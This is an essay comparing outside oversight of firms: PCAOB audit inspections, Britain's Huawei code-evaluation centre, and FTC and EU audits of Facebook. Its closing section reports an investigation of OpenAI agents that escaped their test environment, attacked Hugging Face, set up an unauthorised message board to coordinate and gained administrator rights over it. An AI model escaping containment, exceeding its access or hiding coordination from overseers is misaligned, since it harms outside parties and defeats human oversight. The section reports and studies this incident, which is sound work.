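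In August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with the Chinese authorities that allowed it to choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete working papers and interview the auditors. Its staff tested the agreement that autumn, and on 15 December the PCAOB announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. In a statement quoted by Going Concern, it also warned that this was not "a clean bill of health" for the firms.

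The first results, published in May 2023, confirmed the warning. The PCAOB found serious deficiencies in all four audits it reviewed at KPMG Huazhen, on the mainland, and in three of the four it reviewed at PwC Hong Kong. The audits included those of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, which the Chinese authorities had previously kept from inspectors.

Eight audits are too few to measure the quality of auditing in China, and the PCAOB said that high deficiency rates were common in first inspections elsewhere. The Accountant reported that the PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, told reporters the findings showed the Act had worked. The findings do show that the new access let inspectors find serious faults. *US Regulator Finds Deficiencies in Chinese Audits by KPMG and PwC* (Sun, 2023) notes that the firms still got the usual year to repair any faults criticised in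 Part II.

The threat of delisting probably worked because it put pressure on the Chinese government, which could lift the restrictions. An accounting firm in Beijing could not change Chinese law, and its staff might have faced punishment at home for ignoring it. Delisting would have cut Chinese companies, some of them state-owned, off from American investors, so the government had its own reason to compromise. The threat was also credible because Congress had set the deadline and the SEC could not simply let it pass. American regulators could already have removed the accounting firms from the PCAOB's register, which would have left the firms' clients without an acceptable auditor, but they had not done so.

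The Act may not have been China's only reason to settle in 2022. Carrying out the threat of delisting would also have hurt American shareholders who had done nothing wrong. And a company that values secrecy more than American investors can give up its listing, after which the PCAOB has no claim on its auditor's papers.

### The new board and the fall in findings

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspections of the Big Four, which found far fewer faulty audits than before. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a PCAOB lawyer, questions the improvement. The table shows the share of inspected audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion.

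| Year of inspection | Big Four together | Ernst & Young |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 26% | 37% |
| 2024 | 20% | 28% |
| 2025 | 8% | 5% |

Kramer puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's improvement from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. Such a calculation treats the audits as random draws, so it cannot rule out that the PCAOB chose easier ones in 2025. The firms may also have become better at auditing, though earlier trends pointed to a smaller improvement, with a deficiency rate of 14% to 17%. KPMG's bank audits also seemed to improve in 2016, but its staff had learned in advance which audits the PCAOB would inspect.

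Kramer suspects that officials became more lenient. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has cut the PCAOB's budget and replaced all but one of its board members. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, retired from Ernst & Young in 2019 after forty years there, according to the SEC (2026). In July 2026 a large law firm told clients there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

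All four reports had the same date in 2025, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for Ernst & Young. Kramer thinks the most likely explanation is that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings its staff had proposed. He has little direct evidence for this and admits that it is speculation. A report could also be late because the firm argued for a long time and lost. Releasing the drafts could settle the question, but the law forbids the PCAOB from doing so. Kramer suggests that the firms' clients ask to see them, since a firm may show its own draft to the directors who oversee a client's audit. Congress could probably ask for them too.

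The PCAOB is also changing what it inspects. Its new quality-control standard, QC 1000, requires firms to evaluate their own controls every year. The PCAOB adopted the standard in 2024, postponed it by a year and then loosened some of its requirements in September 2026. The PCAOB says firms now have to keep the related documents for five years instead of seven. Five years leaves little margin if a case takes almost four, as Deloitte's did. The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, and the standard takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

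Logothetis wants inspections to concentrate on these controls because he thinks many faulty audits result from poor training, supervision or leadership. In remarks on the PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*, he said he hoped to try the new approach in 2027 and adopt it fully in 2028. He also wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could help inspectors find problems sooner, but if a firm's assessment misses or understates a problem, they may look elsewhere. Bank examiners took a similar risk when they relied on a bank's own controls.

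The change could also leave the public with less information, because if inspectors spend more time on controls, more of their findings may go into Part II and stay private. How much more will depend on how many individual audits they still review. The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) keeps those reviews as a supplement to the new approach, and Logothetis has said their number could rise.

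## Huawei's code: a laboratory paid for by the firm and overseen by the state

Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, makes equipment that carries phone calls and internet traffic. From 2010, a laboratory in Banbury, Oxfordshire, examined the products Huawei sold to British networks. Huawei owned and funded the laboratory, and British intelligence officials guided its work. The examiners read the code that Huawei's programmers had written, but they could not be sure that British networks were running the same code. PCAOB inspectors can at least read the same working papers that an auditor relied on.

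### Who controlled the laboratory

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an agreement between Huawei and the government, which wanted to manage the risks of using Huawei's equipment in important national networks. The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All of them needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018*. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. Three failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave.

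GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, directed the appointment of the centre's senior staff. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) approved the list of products to examine each year, after discussing priorities with the centre and the network operators.

In 2014 the government added an Oversight Board, which reported every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired it, and an executive from Huawei's headquarters was deputy chair. Its other members included two managers from Huawei's British company, the centre's managing director, civil servants, and representatives of BT and Vodafone. The Board worked by consensus, but GCHQ could settle any disagreement.

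The Board also hired Ernst & Young each year, at the government's expense, to audit whether the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters. The auditors checked whether headquarters could influence the centre through its budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products or reports. They also checked whether Huawei sent the hardware the centre asked for within 12 weeks and the source code within 30 days.

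They found only minor faults. In 2019, Huawei was late with five of 30 hardware requests and three of 27 software requests, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*. Huawei also received three reports on low-impact problems before the NCSC or the operators did, and the centre changed its system to prevent this from happening again.

The next audit showed how far the centre's independence depended on Huawei's consent. The centre's managing director controlled its budget and hiring under a letter of authority from Huawei that expired on 20 December 2020. The replacement came late, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. Ernst & Young found no sign that the delay had changed the centre's budget, but a laboratory with its own legal powers would not have needed the letter.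 In the same year, a contractual matter limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined, and the Board objected to this limit.

Ernst & Young did not assess the competence of the centre's staff. The NCSC assessed them itself and regularly called them "world-class". The Shape of Code's *The 2019 Huawei cyber security evaluation report* (2019), a post on a software blog, questioned what they were world-class at and repeated a rumour that the centre had trouble attracting good software engineers. The faults the centre found are better evidence of its competence than either the praise or the rumour.

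### Is the inspected code the installed code?

Programmers write source code, which other programmers can read. A program called a compiler turns it into a binary, the machine instructions that the equipment runs. Experts can analyse a binary directly, but this is slow because the compiler discards most of the names and comments that explain what the code is for. The centre therefore needed the source code, and needed to know that it had produced the binary in use. A firm could show inspectors clean code and install something else, or send them the wrong version by mistake. Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem when they test one saved copy of a model and the developer releases another.

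The centre's solution was a test of binary equivalence. Huawei would supply the complete source code and the build environment, meaning the compilers, scripts and settings that turn the code into a product. The centre would build the product in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei had released from China. The two could differ, provided every difference could be explained. For instance, a binary might contain its build time, which would differ harmlessly. The centre would then know what was in the released version and could check whether an operator had installed it.

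The test needs a repeatable build, one that gives the same result every time from the same code and tools. Some of Huawei's tools could produce different binaries from the same source. Suppose that two honest builds of a product differ in 10,000 places, and that a hidden change would add 20 more. To be sure of finding the 20, an examiner would have to explain the other 10,000. If honest builds always matched, the examiner would see only the 20.

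The Board warned that a successful test gives no assurance about the quality or security of the code, since a faulty program can match its source perfectly. An altered compiler could also add the same hidden instructions to both builds, which would then match. Inspectors therefore have to examine the build tools as well as the code.

The centre took years to get this far:

| Year | Progress towards equivalence |
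|---|---|
| 2011 | The centre's first attempt fails because headquarters has been sending only part of the source code |
| 2016 | The centre reports faults in how Huawei builds its software, and Huawei rejects the findings. In December Huawei promises complete code and equivalence for all products |
| 2017 | Headquarters sends all the code again, and every new package contains more than the old one |
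| 2018 | The centre can repeatably build one of four trial products, but no operator is able to install that version |
| 2019 | The centre verifies eight builds |
| 2020 | Huawei supplies eight builds that meet the test, and promises the same for every product it sells to British networks from December |

The code missing in the first row may have been left out for an innocent reason. A team at headquarters had been extracting only the parts for the features that British operators had bought. As a result, the centre spent about six years unable to rebuild the products it was assessing. Ernst & Young's checks on delivery times would not have revealed the problem, because an incomplete package can still arrive on time.

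Even so, the public summary of the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017) reported that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". According to the 2018 report, the full 2017 report had already described the partial code and the failure to build products repeatably. Readers of the summary alone would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

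Huawei's many versions of each product also made equivalence less useful. In 2019 four British operators were using five versions of Huawei's 5G base station, the equipment that connects phones to the network. Huawei said all five came from a single worldwide product line, but the NCSC saw no evidence for this, so the centre had to analyse each version separately and could not rely on work done in other countries. The centre verified only eight builds that year, though it completed 42 product evaluations. Huawei had produced those eight builds as a special project for Britain, which the NCSC doubted would last. The NCSC wanted equivalence to be a routine result of how Huawei made software.

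### What the examiners found

In July 2018 the Board reduced its conclusion to "limited assurance", partly because of the lack of equivalence and partly because many Huawei products contained an old operating system made by another company. That company would end normal support in 2020, although Huawei intended some of the products to stay in use for longer. All the programs running on the system shared one area of memory, so an attacker who broke into one could take over the others.

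The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019*, published in March, was harsher and concluded that Huawei's software engineering had "serious and systematic defects". The centre had completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, up from 27 the year before, and had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to operators. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) called the Board's report the most detailed public statement of concern about the security of Huawei's products that any national government had made up to then.

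One of the most effective checks took place at Huawei's offices in Shanghai in June 2018. Huawei described its procedure for tracking software components from outside suppliers and showed some general evidence that staff followed it. NCSC officials then picked one component themselves, OpenSSL, and had engineers search Huawei's live development database for it. OpenSSL is a free library of encryption code that often handles data from untrusted parts of a network, so it has to be kept up to date. The search showed that Huawei allowed its products to use an unmanageable number of versions, some of them unsupported or with known vulnerabilities. Unlike KPMG with its leaked list, Huawei had no chance to prepare, because the officials chose the component and saw the results in the same visit.

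The centre then compared two successive versions of Huawei's 4G base station software. Huawei had intended the later version to include its improvements.

| OpenSSL code in the 4G base station | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 70, of 4 OpenSSL versions | 6, of 2 versions |
| Partial copies | 304, of 14 versions | 17, of 3 versions |
| Small fragments | From 10 versions | From 10 versions |

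Duplicates are dangerous because each new flaw in OpenSSL has to be fixed in every copy that contains it. With 374 full and partial copies, someone was likely to miss one. Huawei had removed most of the copies by the later version, but that version still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating from 2006.

Huawei's programmers also broke the company's own rules for handling memory. Some older functions copy data without checking that it fits in the available space, which can let an attacker overwrite other parts of memory. Huawei required its programmers to use safer replacements. In software that dealt directly with outside traffic, the centre counted more than 5,000 uses of safe functions for copying blocks of memory and more than 600 uses of unsafe ones. For copying text, about 22% of the uses were of unsafe functions.

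In some of the source code, programmers had redefined functions with "safe" names so that they called the unsafe versions. The Board thought some programmers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it. An inspector who searched the source code for the names of unsafe functions could have missed these calls. The centre had counted the functions in the binary, where the misleading names made no difference.

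The Board used "limited assurance" to mean that it doubted whether anyone could manage the risks over the long term while Huawei made software in this way. It was not saying that British networks had become less secure, and the NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused the defects.

Huawei's chairman at the time, Guo Ping, responded to the report on 1 April 2019, and Huawei (2019) announced that the report confirmed the company's technology had no "backdoors", or hidden ways in. The report does not support that claim, because the centre could not yet show that the code it had read was the code in use. The centre therefore could not rule out a backdoor in code it had never seen.

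### Harsh conclusions and private vulnerabilities

The centre did not publish the individual vulnerabilities. From 2012 it normally sent each one at the same time to the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters, so that the people who could repair or contain the flaw knew about it. If a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could delay giving Huawei the full details while British operators protected themselves, as it did in 2019.

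The Board could still be blunt in public because most of its criticism was about how Huawei worked. An attacker who reads that a base station once contained 70 copies of OpenSSL learns that Huawei is careless, but still has to find a flaw that can be reached from outside. The Board also did not name the old operating system. It published this much technical detail partly to justify giving lower assurance and partly to warn operators that had no seat on the Board.

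Huawei had some influence over what appeared in the Board's reports. The Board's rules prohibited members from disclosing confidential information without its owner's consent, and the Board took account of Huawei's objections that particular matters were commercially sensitive, provided it could still report the risks properly. The Board, including its Huawei members, unanimously approved every report from 2018 to 2021. This made the findings hard for Huawei to dispute, and after the 2018 report a spokesman told Computer Weekly that the company was grateful for the feedback and committed to addressing the problems. Unanimity could also have softened the wording, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the drafts.

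The Board said each of these reports contained its full analysis, with no confidential annex. Bank supervisors, by contrast, kept their conclusions about Silicon Valley Bank private until the bank failed.

Members of the public could judge Huawei's progress without seeing its code by comparing each year's report with the one before. In 2018 the Board expected the three remaining trial products to have repeatable builds by the middle of the year, and all products to have them by mid-2020. A reader of the 2019 report could see that the first deadline had passed and that the NCSC now thought Huawei should rebuild its whole process from scratch. Without the code, though, the public could not count the copies of OpenSSL themselves, tell which products were worst or test whether a repair had worked.

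### Did the arrangement work?

Both the NCSC and Huawei thought so. In its *Media Statement Regarding the 2019 HCSEC Oversight Board Report*, Huawei called the discovery of the problems a sign of the "model working properly", the same phrase the Board had used. There is a good case for this view. The NCSC had noticed the problem with the old operating system when Huawei had not, and the centre's reports helped operators plan their defences. The centre also understood the faults well enough for the NCSC to tell Huawei how to repair them in an emergency, as it did in 2019 after the centre found critical vulnerabilities in broadband equipment.

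Repairs did eventually follow. By the close of 2019, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17% of the circuit boards that used the old operating system. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, and 23% reached the end of their supported life, which left 25%. Huawei also fixed every vulnerability the centre reported in 2020.

The same history also suggests a failure. British officials first asked Huawei in 2010 to keep proper control of its code, tools and versions. The centre described many of the remaining problems in 2016, but Huawei rejected its findings. By 2019 the Board was sure that those problems existed across the company's products. In October 2018 Huawei had to produce a plan for repairing one product, the 4G base station. It mostly described its existing procedures instead of planning repairs, and made no real progress in another four weeks. Its 2019 patch for the broadband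 equipment added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

The arrangement was therefore much better at finding faults than at getting Huawei to change how it worked. The Board had no say in what operators bought. One operator had installed a text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation, expecting to move to a version that the centre could assess. By July 2018 it had not done so. Huawei also faced no fixed penalty for missing a deadline, unlike the accounting firms that the PCAOB inspects.

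Publicity may have helped a little. Some months after the critical report of July 2018, and after a letter from the NCSC, Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its software engineering. The Board welcomed the money but called it a budget for "as yet unspecified activities". Two years later Huawei was fixing the particular faults the centre pointed out, but the Board saw "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software during 2020. A firm can spend years fixing the faults an inspector finds without changing the habits that produce them.

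### Why Britain removed Huawei from its 5G networks

In July 2020 the government ordered mobile operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks within seven years, as Silicon UK's *Oversight Board Again Flags Huawei Security Concerns* reported. The centre's findings were not the official reason for the order.

The United States put Huawei on a trade blacklist in May 2019, and in May 2020 it tightened its rules on goods foreign companies make with American technology. Huawei was already replacing American components in its products, and the centre expected to need more staff time and expertise to examine the new hardware. The NCSC concluded that the tighter rules would prevent it and the centre from giving enough assurance about some future products. The Oversight Board had no input into the decision.

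The timing supports the official explanation. In January 2020, after two reports offering only limited assurance, the government was still willing to let operators use Huawei equipment under restrictions, with the centre continuing its work. The main change between January and July that the NCSC cited was in American law. The centre's findings may have mattered indirectly, since ministers who knew that Huawei's software was poor had less reason to accept new uncertainty about its hardware. The government may also have had diplomatic reasons that it did not give.

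The American restrictions also made it hard for the inspectors to buy some of their testing tools, because their centre was part of Huawei's British company, which was on the blacklist too. In November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a new company that was not on the blacklist, though Huawei still owned that company indirectly.

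## Facebook and the large platforms: audits ordered by a regulator and bought by the firm

When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook in 2011, it ordered the company to have an outside professional assess its privacy controls. Facebook chose and paid the assessor. The FTC was less involved than British officials were with Huawei's laboratory in Banbury. Huawei paid for that laboratory, but the officials helped to choose what it examined and led the board that oversaw it.

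The FTC had accused Facebook of telling users that they could limit who saw their information while letting outside app developers collect it anyway. When a member of the public asked for a fine, the FTC (2012) replied that it had no authority to seek one for the original violations, but that Facebook could face penalties if it broke the new order. The order took effect in August 2012. It required a comprehensive privacy programme and an assessment within 180 days, then another every two years for 20 years, according to *Facebook’s 2011 FTC Consent Order* by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group. An FTC official had to approve the assessor.

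### What PwC examined

Facebook chose PwC to assess its privacy programme, according to the Daily Herald. Before each assessment, Facebook's managers described the programme and formally asserted that its controls worked. At the first assessment, the programme consisted of nine assertions and 61 controls, according to a letter EPIC (2018) obtained from the FTC's records. PwC (2018) then questioned staff, watched them work and inspected documents to check whether the controls operated as described.

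PwC tested Facebook's controls itself, but Facebook decided which controls there were to test. In its report on 2013 to 2015, PwC described the criteria as "Company-specific". A company could therefore pass this kind of test despite a serious gap that its list of controls did not cover. PwC's scope also excluded whether Facebook was obeying the law. Some companies that Facebook had bought still ran independently. According to the letter, they benefited from a number of the controls PwC had tested, but this does not mean that PwC had tested those companies.

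In its report covering February 2015 to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. PwC had used the same words in its first report, which covered the six months to February 2013.

In December 2015, well inside the later period, Facebook executives learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had misappropriated users' data, according to CBS News. The firm had bought data on more than 80 million people, collected through a personality quiz on Facebook. Facebook did not tell those people at the time. Most of the collection took place in 2014, so PwC's previous assessment had missed it too.

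The public could not find out whether Facebook had told PwC. The FTC's copy of the later report has 54 pages, more than half of them completely blacked out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Audit of Facebook’s privacy practices found no problems* (2018). The redactions hid much of what PwC had tested. The codes beside them cite a section of the FTC's own statute and the same exemption for confidential commercial information that had kept INPO's nuclear reports private. If Facebook did not tell PwC, the audit failed for lack of access. If PwC knew and still gave a favourable opinion, its criteria were too weak or it applied them too leniently.

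PwC's next assessment ran to February 2019, while the FTC was investigating Facebook over the scandal. According to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*, PwC could not complete the work but wrote that, if it had, it would have found the controls not effective enough. Among other faults, Facebook had not properly authorised app developers, had no appropriate procedure for handling privacy incidents, and had not properly vetted new products. Some of these weaknesses probably predated the assessment. PwC may have looked harder once Congress and the FTC were looking too, but the redactions make it impossible to compare its tests from one report to the next.

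### A stricter order

In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new order, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), which took effect in April 2020 after a court approved it. Facebook still selects the assessor and an FTC official still has to approve the choice, but the order changed most of the other terms.

| Weakness of the earlier assessments | New rule | What Facebook still controls |
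|---|---|---|
| PwC judged a programme that Facebook had defined | The order lists what the programme must contain, and the assessor must judge each part | The design of individual safeguards |
| Readers could not tell how far PwC relied on managers | No finding may rely primarily on managers' assertions, and the assessor must identify the evidence for each finding | Most of the documents and staff that supply the evidence |
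| Facebook may not have told PwC about misused data | Facebook must disclose all material facts. It must also report any confirmed misuse by outside developers that affects 500 or more users to the assessor and the FTC within 30 days | The investigation that confirms the misuse |
| Managers could control the assessor's contact with the board | Independent directors meet the assessor every quarter, partly without managers, and must approve its appointment or removal | The initial choice of assessor, and the fee |

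Facebook, not the assessor, sends the finished report to the FTC. The FTC can still check it, because the assessor must hand over its working documents within ten days of a request and cannot refuse on grounds of confidentiality or legal privilege. Facebook may withhold privileged papers from the assessor, and has a reason to, since anything the assessor holds could reach the FTC. American banks have less reason to withhold such papers from their supervisors, because they can share them without losing the right to withhold them from others.

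The order also requires Facebook to keep for five years any document that calls its compliance into question. This helps an auditor who worries about missing records, although Facebook decides which documents qualify. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, must certify every quarter that the programme complies, but he may rely on certificates from his staff.

### Protiviti's report and the FTC's response

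Facebook chose the consulting firm Protiviti as its new assessor, and the FTC and the Justice Department approved the choice. In its first report, which covered the six months to April 2021, Protiviti said it had not relied primarily on managers' assertions. It found that the main foundations of a privacy programme were in place, but that some were more complete than others and that "substantial additional work" was needed.

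Facebook and the FTC drew very different conclusions from this report. In the letter it sent with the report, Facebook (2021) called the order a "watershed moment" and emphasised its redesigned programme and the extensive access it had given the assessor. It also mentioned the gaps and noted that it had predicted the need for more work. In public, Facebook's *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (2021) presented the report as an objective view and the first step in a long process. The FTC later argued that the most serious deficiencies, and the number of them, created substantial risks to the public. Its record describes the gaps in more than 1,000 numbered paragraphs.

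Outsiders cannot judge who was closer to the truth, because the public copy of the assessment is redacted. *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance* (Swift, 2021) describes the copy that Swift's news service, MLex, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. The redactions removed the explanation of the gaps and Protiviti's method for testing whether outside apps stayed within their permissions, the problem that had led to the order. They also removed the number of documents Protiviti reviewed and the number of people it interviewed. Meta, as Facebook's parent company is now called, said the FTC had decided on the redactions, with advice from Meta and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information. The number of interviews, however, seems unlikely to have been useful to a competitor.

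In May 2023 the FTC proposed to tighten the order again, in its *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*. The changes would bar Meta from profiting from data about users under 18, and from releasing any new or changed product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme fully complied and had no material gaps. The FTC also accused Meta of misleading users, alleging that some apps had continued to receive people's private data after Meta said they would be cut off, and that coding errors had let children talk to people their parents had not approved.

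The pause on new products would give Meta a strong reason to repair its programme. It would also make a favourable report very valuable to Meta, which pays for it. If the assessor withheld confirmation for a month, Meta could lose far more than the assessment fee, so the FTC would need to watch the assessor more closely than before.

Meta complained that the FTC had acted just before the assessor was due to report on later improvements, according to Fortune (2023). The complaint has some merit, because the FTC's published case relied on an assessment that ended in April 2021, and under the order's timetable the next full report was due within about two months. But the FTC could reasonably argue that it had waited long enough.

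Meta disputes the facts and the FTC's power to change the order. In March 2024 an appeals court refused to halt the proceeding while Meta pursued its constitutional claims, according to Mehrotra (2024). The commissioners decided in January 2025 that they had the power, but an appeals court later sent a separate part of the dispute back to a lower court, as Law360's *DC Circ. Orders Closer Look At FTC's $5B Meta Privacy Deal* reported. On 12 November 2026 Meta's lawyer was still arguing that the federal court in DC, not the FTC, had jurisdiction over the settlement, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. Protiviti took about eight months to examine the programme and report on it, and more than five years after that report, the FTC and Meta have not settled whether the FTC can change the order because of it.

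### Yearly audits in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act requires a yearly audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook. The European Commission enforces this rule. Under Article 37, the platform must pay an outside auditor, give it access to relevant data and premises, and not interfere with its work. The fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the matters it audits in the year before or after the audit, and can audit the same platform for no more than ten years in a row. Unlike the FTC, the European Commission does not approve the platform's choice of auditor in advance.

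The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. An auditor who cannot examine something or reach a conclusion must explain why. Unless the overall opinion is positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or justify doing something else.

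Article 42 requires the platform to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. The platform may first remove confidential information and anything that could endanger security or harm users. It must send the complete version to the Commission and the national regulator, with its reasons for each removal. Regulators can therefore compare the two versions and judge whether the removals were justified.

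The first reports came out in November 2024. Ernst & Young audited Meta and Google, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter. Many of the overall opinions were negative, including the one on X. The strict rule partly explains this, because a platform that broke one minor duty received the same overall opinion as one that broke several serious ones. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, and the public can read them, whereas most of the detail about which parts of Facebook's programme Protiviti had criticised was redacted from what the American public could read.

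Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. They had reason to be cautious, because the Commission might soon contradict them, but readers therefore learned least about the conduct that most concerned the regulator. Auditors also could not test how platforms gave approved researchers access to internal data, because the rules for that access did not take effect until October 2025.

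The Act's broadest duties are also hard to audit. Platforms must assess "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or to children, and take reasonable and effective measures against them, but the Act does not define how much is enough. Each platform gives its auditor the benchmarks that the platform uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may reject a benchmark as too easy, but then has to defend a different one to the platform, which is its client and has a large legal department. PwC had a similar problem with Facebook's own list of controls.

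It is too early to say how much the European audits help enforcement. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million over its paid blue ticks, its archive of advertisements and researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before X's first audit report came out, so the audit did not prompt the investigation.

### Does it matter who pays?

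An assessor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient, and the same worry applies to Accenture's work for Anthropic. Regulators accept audits paid for by the firm largely because they save public money. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the Daily Herald that the country had been trying to oversee companies like Facebook "on the cheap". Defenders can answer that the regulator approves the auditor, the law sets the criteria, and the auditor is liable for bad work.

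Facebook's record gives this defence some support. Facebook hired both PwC and Protiviti, yet PwC's last report was unfavourable and Protiviti's was critical enough for the FTC to base a case on it. Payment evidently does not decide the result. But both reports came during or soon after a scandal, so the attention may have mattered more than better rules. Protiviti was also examining a new programme, and managers can accept criticism more easily when they can still say they are building the programme.

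Approval seems the weakest of the three safeguards. It can exclude an unqualified firm, but the 2012 order already required it, and approval did not change the questions PwC asked. Fixed criteria help more. The FTC had specified the programme, and Protiviti had to assess each part of it, so Facebook could not narrow the assessment by leaving a subject off its list.

Liability deters auditors from being lenient only if someone is likely to discover the leniency. Suppose an assessor expects to earn $5 million from future work for a platform, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that work from 10% to 50%. A harsh report would then cost the assessor $2 million on average. If being exposed as too lenient would cost it $20 million, leniency is more profitable whenever the chance of exposure is below 10%. Heavy redaction makes exposure less likely because outside experts cannot check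 the tests. PwC also stated that its report was solely for the use of Facebook and the FTC, which would make it harder for users to claim that they had relied on it.

So far the large penalties have fallen on the platform. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for false statements about its privacy practices, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. But the case concerned what Meta had told the public, so it gives an assessor little extra reason to investigate thoroughly.

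The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution for the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly selected some plants for a different system (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate work. These auditors were about 80% less likely than those under the usual system to report falsely that a plant was within the legal limits, and the plants then cut their pollution.

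The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from no longer letting plants pay their auditors directly. A second team can also measure chimney smoke more easily than it can repeat a six-month review of a company's privacy controls. Even so, a regulator could copy much of the system by collecting the fee from the platform, choosing the auditor itself and having another firm repeat a few tests.

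A settlement between Meta and 29 American states goes part of the way towards this. A court approved it on 26 August 2026, in a case about harm to children and teenagers. Meta and a committee of the states will choose the auditor together, according to Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children*. The auditor will publish summaries of its reports and review Meta's plans to correct any serious failures. A joint choice gives the auditor a reason to keep the states' trust as well as Meta's, although each side could block a candidate it thought too favourable to the other.

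## Investigations of OpenAI after its agents entered outside systems

OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate a serious incident in the summer of 2026. It first gave them two days, then extended this to six, far less than the eight months Protiviti had at Facebook.

In July, hundreds of agents (AI models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer) escaped the environment where OpenAI was testing them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could study its own servers, and it published a technical timeline of the intrusion. But only OpenAI had the transcripts, which record each agent's actions and chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works). Anyone investigating why the agents attacked needed those transcripts.

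### Six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do and how they behave, wanted independent researchers to investigate such incidents or at least review the developer's own investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, and the results appeared on 26 August in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another nonprofit. They visited OpenAI three times and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 of free credits for running OpenAI's models.

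OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and it agreed on seven questions with the investigation team. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation, its planned repairs and whether the behaviour fitted a broader pattern.

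For the first two visits, the team worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. This method misses anything the firm did not think to search for, as the Post Office inquiry discovered. The team pointed out the gap in a private report, and OpenAI invited them back and gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. These came from agents that had used a message board, which the agents had set up, without permission, to talk to one another. The two sets overlapped and together held about 1,300 transcripts.

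The team then tested whether this collection was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, although many of the transcripts had small gaps. Auditors rarely have such a good check for missing records, but this one was not fully independent because OpenAI also supplied the copy of the board. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI made the copy, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the board, so the team could not rule out that agents had altered the board.

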